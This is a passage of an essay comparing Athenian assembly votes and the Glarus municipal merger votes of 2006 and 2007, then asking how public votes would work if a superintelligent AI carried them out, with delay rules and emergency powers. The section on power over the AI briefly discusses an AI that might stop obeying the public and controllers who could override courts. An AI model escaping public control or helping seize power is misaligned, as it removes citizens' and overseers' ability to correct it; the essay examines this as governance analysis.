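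The quality of the debates varied. At the same meeting, a citizen proposed limiting the pay of government members to 170,000 francs a year, about 20,000 less than parliament had set. One supporter said that public anger was rising and leading to crime, until Marti told him to keep to the subject. He then repeated his motion and said that the government's greed had to be curbed. An opponent recalled that the Landsgemeinde had transferred decisions about pay to parliament in 1971 because speakers at an earlier meeting had spitefully attacked teachers. Most voters rejected the limit. This is only one case, but a crowd that was easy to inflame would probably have accepted the limit.

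Impatience was a more obvious problem than intimidation. In a debate on taxes that day, Marti stopped a woman from speaking after loud complaints from the crowd. He also asked the speakers on the merger to be brief so that everyone who wanted to speak could. But the minutes contain nothing like the threats at the Arginusae trial.

### The second vote in 2007

In June 2007 a committee began collecting signatures for an extraordinary Landsgemeinde to cancel the merger. More than 2,000 people, about one inhabitant in nineteen, signed. The committee called the decision rash and completely unprepared. It cited article 118 of the cantonal constitution, under which the municipalities concerned had to approve any change in their number. It said many voters had not understood what they were deciding, because the booklet had not mentioned this article.

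In their reply, Kanton Glarus' *Antrag betr. Aufhebung der Beschlussfassung der Landsgemeinde vom 7. Mai 2006* (2007), the authorities pointed out that the Landsgemeinde had the power to amend the constitution, and that the Federal Supreme Court had dismissed two complaints in November 2006, as far as it considered them. The court had also accepted that a citizen could propose three municipalities when the booklet proposed ten. Both chambers of the federal parliament had approved the constitutional amendment. The authorities reasonably asked why the committee had waited a year to object.

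This legal answer was strong, but it meant that article 118 protected the municipalities only as long as the Landsgemeinde wanted it to. The Athenian clause that protected the reserve of a thousand talents had much the same limit.

The extraordinary meeting took place on 25 November 2007, more than eighteen months after the first vote. So many people came that Marti asked the crowd to move closer together and let others in. Of the 18 speakers, eight wanted to cancel the merger and ten to keep it, with young people on both sides. David Reifler argued that courage meant being willing to question oneself, and that it was wrong to cling blindly to a badly prepared decision. Hanspeter Zweifel, the mayor of Linthal, quoted an economist who called the reduction to three municipalities "Riesenblödsinn", or utter nonsense. Thomas Hefti, the mayor of Schwanden, had not originally favoured three but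 now thought the canton should make the best of them.

According to Kanton Glarus' *Protokoll der ausserordentlichen Landsgemeinde vom 25. November 2007* (2007), the voters refused to cancel the merger and rejected a proposal to turn the whole canton into a single municipality. Kanton Glarus' *Gemeindestrukturreform im Kt. Glarus* records a clear majority for keeping three municipalities, whereas the final vote in 2006 had been too close to judge at the first attempt.

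This does not prove that people had become more enthusiastic about the merger. Hundreds of people had been working on the new municipalities for more than a year, and cancelling it would have wasted much of that effort. The government and parliament now defended a plan they had originally opposed. The voters were also different, partly because 16- and 17-year-olds were voting for the first time. Some voters probably still thought three municipalities were a mistake but did not want to start again.

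The three new municipalities, Glarus Nord, Glarus and Glarus Süd, replaced the old ones on 1 January 2011. *Fusions-Check zeigt insgesamt positive Entwicklung der drei Glarner Gemeinden seit Fusion*, a study by HTW Chur, a Swiss university of applied sciences, measured 47 indicators before and after the merger. Most had improved, though citizens' participation was one of the weaker areas. Weber reports in *War die Fusion ein Erfolg?* (2016) that residents of all three municipalities were more satisfied with life than before. These before-and-after comparisons cannot show how much of the improvement came from the merger.

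By the test applied to the Athenian votes, the decision of 2006 was sudden but not impulsive, since most voters did not want to undo it when they had the chance. The Athenians soon regretted their first vote on Mytilene, but a crowd can adopt a drastic change from the floor in one morning without regretting it soon afterwards. The voters of Glarus also had much longer to reconsider. They approved the merger more than four and a half years before it was due to take effect, and they still had three years left when they voted again. Even after 2011 they could have divided the municipalities again, though at some expense. No canton can declare war or order an execution, so the Glarus votes are not evidence of how its Landsgemeinde would have handled the decisions that Athens could not reverse.

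## What changes when a superintelligent AI carries out the vote

Suppose a public votes on what a superintelligent AI should do, and the AI does it. The AI understands what the voters meant, can carry out any order that is physically possible, and starts as soon as the result is known. Nobody has built such a system or knows how to make one reliably obedient. Even if it did obey, whether the voters would give it good orders is a separate question.

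No Athenian or Swiss electorate had such a servant. Other people had to carry out each decision, and that usually took time.

| Decision | Time to reverse | Who carried it out, and with what discretion | Who bore the cost | Secret vote | Whether proposers answered for bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing the men of Mytilene, 427 BC | About three days | A general abroad; little | The Mytilenians | No | No |
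| Sicilian expedition, 415 BC | More than two years | Three generals; full powers | The men who sailed, their families and the Sicilians | No | Public anger, but no known trials |
| Condemning the Arginusae generals, 406 BC | Almost none | Officials in Athens; little | The generals | Doubtful, since each verdict had its own urn | Five men charged, who escaped |
| Glarus merger, 2006 | Over four and a half years | Cantonal and local officials; they settled the details | The canton's residents | No | No |
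| Minaret ban, 2009 | No fixed limit | Building authorities; little | Muslims, most of them without a vote | Yes | No |
| Immigration caps, 2014 | About three years | Parliament; enough to drop the caps | Immigrants and employers, and the whole country if the EU treaties ended | Yes | No |
| Extra pension payment, 2024 | Nearly three years | Parliament; free to choose the funding | Taxpayers and the pension fund | Yes | No |
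| An order to an obedient AI | Possibly seconds | The AI; none | Whoever the order affects | Depends on the rules | Depends on the rules |

For Glarus, the caps, and the pension, the times end when the measure took effect or was due to take effect. Voters could still have repealed it later, but doing so would have been harder.

### Limits that would disappear

Voters can stop an order only if they change their minds, vote again and deliver the new order soon enough:

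time to regret + time to vote again + time to deliver < time to reverse

The Athenians took about a day and a night to regret their decision on Mytilene and vote again. The second ship then took about two days to arrive, while the first took about three, so the city barely survived. An AI would deliver a new order instantly, but it might also finish carrying out the first one within seconds, before anyone could change their mind. This suggests that an obedient AI would have killed the men of Mytilene on the first afternoon. Speed matters much less when voters can undo the result. For example, an AI that began paying a pension within a minute of the vote could stop a year later.

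A superintelligent AI would also replace human agents who might be reluctant to carry out the vote. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, points out in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* that officials and soldiers who refuse or delay unlawful orders are part of what holds governments in check. In South Korea in 2024, several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. Athens offers less support for this argument. Socrates refused to put the Arginusae motion to the vote, but the assembly voted anyway. Paches was about to carry out the decree on Mytilene, and Athenian soldiers did kill the men of Scione and Melos. The Swiss parliament, which dropped the immigration caps in 2016, is a better example of an agent with the power to soften a vote. These few cases suggest that losing human discretion would matter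 most where agents had legal authority or were numerous enough to refuse safely.

Some agents did harm because they were afraid. Nicias stayed at Syracuse partly because he expected the Athenians to execute him if he retreated. An AI that did not fear a trial could have told the voters plainly that the siege had failed.

Athens was also short of money and men, and after losing two forces in Sicily it could not send a third. The shortage did not make voters cautious in 415 BC, when Nicias tried to deter them by naming a high figure and they accepted it. But it seems to have limited how many such expeditions Athens could attempt, and an AI that made ships and soldiers cheap would remove that limit. This is an inference from a single city at war.

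The last limit is that voters may have to fight the war they vote for. Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that citizens who must do the fighting, pay for it and repair the damage will be slow to start a war. In a simple model, a voter supports a war if

gain > own expected loss + weight × other people's loss

where the weight is how much he cares about others compared with himself. Suppose, using invented figures, that he expects to gain 10 and lose 15, that other people will lose 500, and that he gives their losses a weight of 1%. The right-hand side is 15 + 5 = 20, so he votes no. If an AI does the fighting, his own loss falls to zero and the right-hand side to 5. He now votes yes, although the war is just as terrible for everyone else.

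The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. Many of the Athenians who voted for the Sicilian expedition expected to sail with it, but they underestimated the danger, and the poor looked forward to the pay. The risk of personal harm therefore restrains only voters who see it. That risk plausibly also helps explain why Swiss voters kept free movement, which affected their own jobs, but banned minarets, though the two votes differed in many other ways.

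Voters who face no risk themselves may still object to killing by machine. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of nine countries, found that fully autonomous lethal force was the least supported military use of AI in every country. But its respondents were judging a type of weapon, so their answers may not show how they would vote on a particular city that had just enraged them, as the Athenians did when they condemned Mytilene.

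### What an AI could improve

An AI could also keep voters from repeating some past mistakes. No electorate has yet had a superintelligent adviser, so all of these gains are inferred.

The simplest change is that an AI could check facts. It could have told the assembly that Egesta had only thirty talents. That might have changed the first vote on Sicily but probably not the second, when the voters ignored Nicias' warning about the money. Fact-checking would have helped more in the Swiss vote on the marriage tax, when the government's figure was badly wrong and the result was very close.

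Forecasts could have helped voters at the second meeting on Sicily. Suppose an AI had put the chance of losing a fleet of 60 ships at 30%, and of losing one of 134 ships at 20%. The larger fleet would have looked safer, but the AI could also have shown voters that the expected loss rose from 18 ships to about 27. The EU's response to the Swiss caps would have been harder to forecast, because the EU had not yet decided how to respond.

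An AI could also point out contradictory orders before a vote. The Swiss approved a pension payment and then refused the tax to fund it, and in 2014 they voted for immigration caps that conflicted with treaties they had also approved. If the AI chose which order should give way, it would be making policy, as parliament did in 2016, so it would have to return the choice to the voters.

Some people hope that a large electorate will choose well. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) examines a theorem often used to support this hope. It applies to votes between a right and a wrong option. If each voter is slightly more likely than not to be right, and they judge independently, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the electorate grows. With 6,001 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 94% of the time.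 If each is right only 49% of the time, that falls to about 6%. The paper casts doubt on whether these conditions hold when people choose an AI's values. People who want a vote often argue that nobody knows which values are correct, which makes it hard to claim that each voter is likely to be right. The Athenians who voted in 415 BC did not judge independently, because they had all heard the same false report.

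Good advice can also weaken the voters' control. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2023) discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as good as a typical person at every mental task. They argue that if AGI governed better than people did, people would let it choose their priorities as well as carry them out, and would stop using the controls they still had. A public could resist this by requiring a vote on every important aim, but if voters approved whatever the AI recommended, it would still be choosing their priorities.

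The same technology can help campaigners deceive. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) imagines a European country in 2029 where AI drafts an initiative for mass deportations, gathers the signatures in days and floods online forums with invented citizens. The measure passes with 58% of the vote. Opponents would have AI too, and Swiss procedure would reduce part of the threat. Collecting signatures takes up at most 18 of the 58 months that an initiative can normally last, so even if AI did it in days, government, parliament and the campaign could still use the other 40.

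### Power over the AI

Many writers doubt that such an AI would keep obeying the public. They argue that democracy depends on a rough balance of power, in which no official can defeat everyone else. A superintelligence could defeat any army, so no court or legislature could force its controllers to give it up. Elections would continue only as long as those controllers allowed them, even if a democracy had built the system. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, adds that leaders now need citizens' work and that AI could end that dependence.

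Athens fits this argument fairly well. Its citizens rowed the warships and served in the army, and after both oligarchic coups the democrats had enough force of their own to affect the outcome. They would probably have found it much harder to recover power from an oligarchy with an obedient AI.

The main reply is that the argument assumes one system far ahead of all the others. If AI improved slowly and many people had it, each new generation of systems might be too weak to overpower all the copies of the previous one. But spreading powerful systems widely also makes them easier to misuse. Another proposal is to build an AI that refuses some orders. Forethought supports work on "law-following AI", which developers would train to obey the law as well as its instructions. Such an AI would protect people only as well as the laws did, and even after 403 BC, Athens had no known law that would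 have forbidden the killing at Mytilene.

A public that kept control of the AI might still use it badly. Masley contrasts "pluralist" democracy, which stops groups from forcing their way of life on each other, with "homogenizing" democracy, which imposes the majority's values on everyone. In Masley's example, a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim votes on whether Muslims may build a mosque, and probably refuses. The Swiss minaret ban was a milder case. A majority controlling a single AI could enforce such preferences everywhere with no effort, so some writers think liberty would be safer if each person had access to a powerful AI.

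*Reimagining Democracy for AI* objects that people with unrestricted access to such systems could use them to cause massive and irreversible harm, and proposes a mixture of central and decentralised democratic control. Masley also accepts that the public should decide whether people's neighbours may have nuclear weapons. The objection is convincing for abilities that could kill thousands of people, but it gives a majority no reason to control what an AI does for someone in private life.

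### Whether to build it at all

Lazar and Pascal argue that the public should decide whether companies may build AGI, because it would change everyone's life and a few firms are now making that choice. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that the people affected by a system should have a say at several points, starting with whether it may be developed. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. More than 70,000 people signed the statement.

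American opinion seems to favour caution. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligence. The range across the five polls is partly due to differences in question wording, and no respondent was casting a binding vote.

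A national vote would not bind other countries. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) observe that the American and Chinese governments each fear that slowing down would give the other the lead. They compare this to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters eat best if they all cooperate, but each will settle for a hare if he expects the others to desert. Hunters don't have to be forced to cooperate if they are assured that the others will. Landemore and Tang want outside evaluators to verify what the companies are doing, and a citizens' assembly independent of companies and governments to set the pace. Their plan requires both governments to trust that assembly and let inspectors in, and neither has agreed to do so.

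A public that decides to wait can still build a superintelligence later, but it may be unable to undo one that already exists. Waiting is therefore the more reversible choice, unless a rival builds one in the meantime.

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Landemore also proposes a faster, three-stage consultation. Companies would first use their chatbots to ask people around the world what AI should and should not do, and produce a draft within months. Online debates would then correct the draft, and citizens' assemblies and referendums could replace it later. Landemore concedes that the chatbots would not be neutral. *The Economist* compared 25 leading models with survey answers from 88 countries and found some models more secular or individualist than any of those societies. A draft made this way could influence voters for years before the slower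 stages corrected it.

### Better ways of counting votes

*Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) argues that simple majority voting serves diverse societies badly, and recommends methods that record more of what voters want and share out the results in proportion. In Glarus, for example, the government had proposed ten municipalities, and citizens could only raise a hand for an amended version of that plan or for three municipalities, so nobody knows how many of them wanted no merger at all.

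John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, proposes that AI reflect everyone's values, partly to guard against one mistaken moral theory controlling everything. One way to do this is Nash bargaining, which measures how much each group gains compared with a fallback, multiplies the gains and picks the option with the highest product. Suppose plan A is worth 8 to one group and 4 to another, while plan B is worth 6 to each. If the fallback is worth nothing to either group, A scores 32 and B scores 36, so B wins.

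The result depends heavily on the fallback, meaning what happens if the groups disagree. If the first group already has something worth 4, A scores 4 × 4 = 16 and B scores 2 × 6 = 12, so A wins and the first group gets more. People who are content with things as they are therefore have a stronger bargaining position. In Switzerland before 1971, the fallback would have been male suffrage, which suited most of the men who voted. A better method of counting cannot determine who takes part or what the fallback is.

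### Delays and second votes

An AI that acts instantly could be told to wait long enough for voters to regret a decision and vote again. The Athenians regretted their vote on Mytilene overnight, and the first signs of second thoughts about executing the Arginusae generals date from a few months afterward. This suggests that a week's wait would have saved Mytilene without a second ship having to race after the first, and that a year's wait might have saved the generals. No practical wait would have stopped the Sicilian expedition, because the Athenians regretted it only when they were defeated, more than two years after the vote.

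Waiting can also make a decision worse. The festival between the two meetings on the Arginusae generals helped their accusers, and support for the Swiss immigration caps rose during the campaign. Waiting helps most when opponents can speak safely and new evidence can reach the voters.

Requiring a second vote after a delay would make voters use the time to reconsider. If temporary anger produced a wrong majority one time in ten, and the two votes were independent, both would go wrong only one time in a hundred. The drawback is that a sound measure with a 90% chance of winning each vote would pass both only 81% of the time. Real votes are far from independent, because the same false beliefs can last from one vote to the next.

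The Athenian cases suggest three details for such a rule, all of them inferences:

- The second vote should be automatic, because the Mytilenians got theirs only through sympathetic officials.
- It should be secret, because some opponents of the Sicilian expedition were afraid to raise their hands.
- It should be able to confirm, reduce or cancel an order but not enlarge it. Under that rule, the Athenians who wanted a bigger fleet would have had to start the process again.

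Voters could also order the AI to ignore these safeguards, including the waiting period. The conspirators of 411 BC had the Athenian assembly suspend its own safeguards before it abolished the democracy. To prevent a similar move, any repeal of the waiting period would have to be subject to the same wait.

Another option is to vote separately on the aim and the means. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* assigns judgments about values and acceptable risks to citizens, and technical diagnosis to experts. In practice, the two are harder to separate. Athens could have voted to deter revolts and left the method to an AI, which might have chosen a massacre. Bachmann and colleagues note that even the technical design of an AI affects things the public cares about, such as bias and the environment. The Swiss pension votes show that voters may also approve an aim and then reject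 the means. The rules could let an approved aim lapse unless voters also accepted one of several costed plans for achieving it.

A duty to give reasons appears to have made Swiss councils fairer to applicants for citizenship, but thousands of people voting in secret cannot explain a joint decision. A panel of citizens chosen by lot could publish its reasons for an order, and a court could block the order if those reasons were unlawful. This would probably have helped the Arginusae generals, since Callixenus had no good reason for refusing them separate trials. It would have done less for Mytilene, because Cleon gave reasons and nearly half the assembly still agreed with them the next day.

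### The cost of delay in an emergency

All these rules take time, and an enemy may not allow it. When news came in 339 BC that Philip had taken Elatea, the Athenians met the next morning, and a compulsory wait of a month could have been disastrous. A wait is worth having only if

chance of reversal × harm avoided > cost of each day × days of waiting

Suppose voters would reverse 5% of orders of a certain kind, and each reversal would prevent 1,000 units of harm. Giving voters time to reverse an order then prevents 50 units of harm on average. If each day of delay causes 2 units of harm, the wait can last up to 25 days before it does more harm than it prevents. If an attack is under way and each day of delay causes 100 units, the limit is half a day.

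*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that citizens set the limits of emergency action in advance, let officials act quickly within them, and review the officials' conduct afterwards. Swiss parliaments do something similar when they put an urgent law into force before any popular vote. But citizens cannot foresee every emergency, and whoever decides that one has begun gains a great deal of power. Forethought expects that voting, lawmaking and judicial review may all have to run at machine speed, and says it has no great answers about how to do that democratically.

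Emergency powers can also outlast the danger. After the Second World War, the Swiss needed a popular initiative to recover their voting rights. This suggests that an emergency order to an AI should expire on a fixed date unless voters renew it, although the AI may already have done something irreversible by then.
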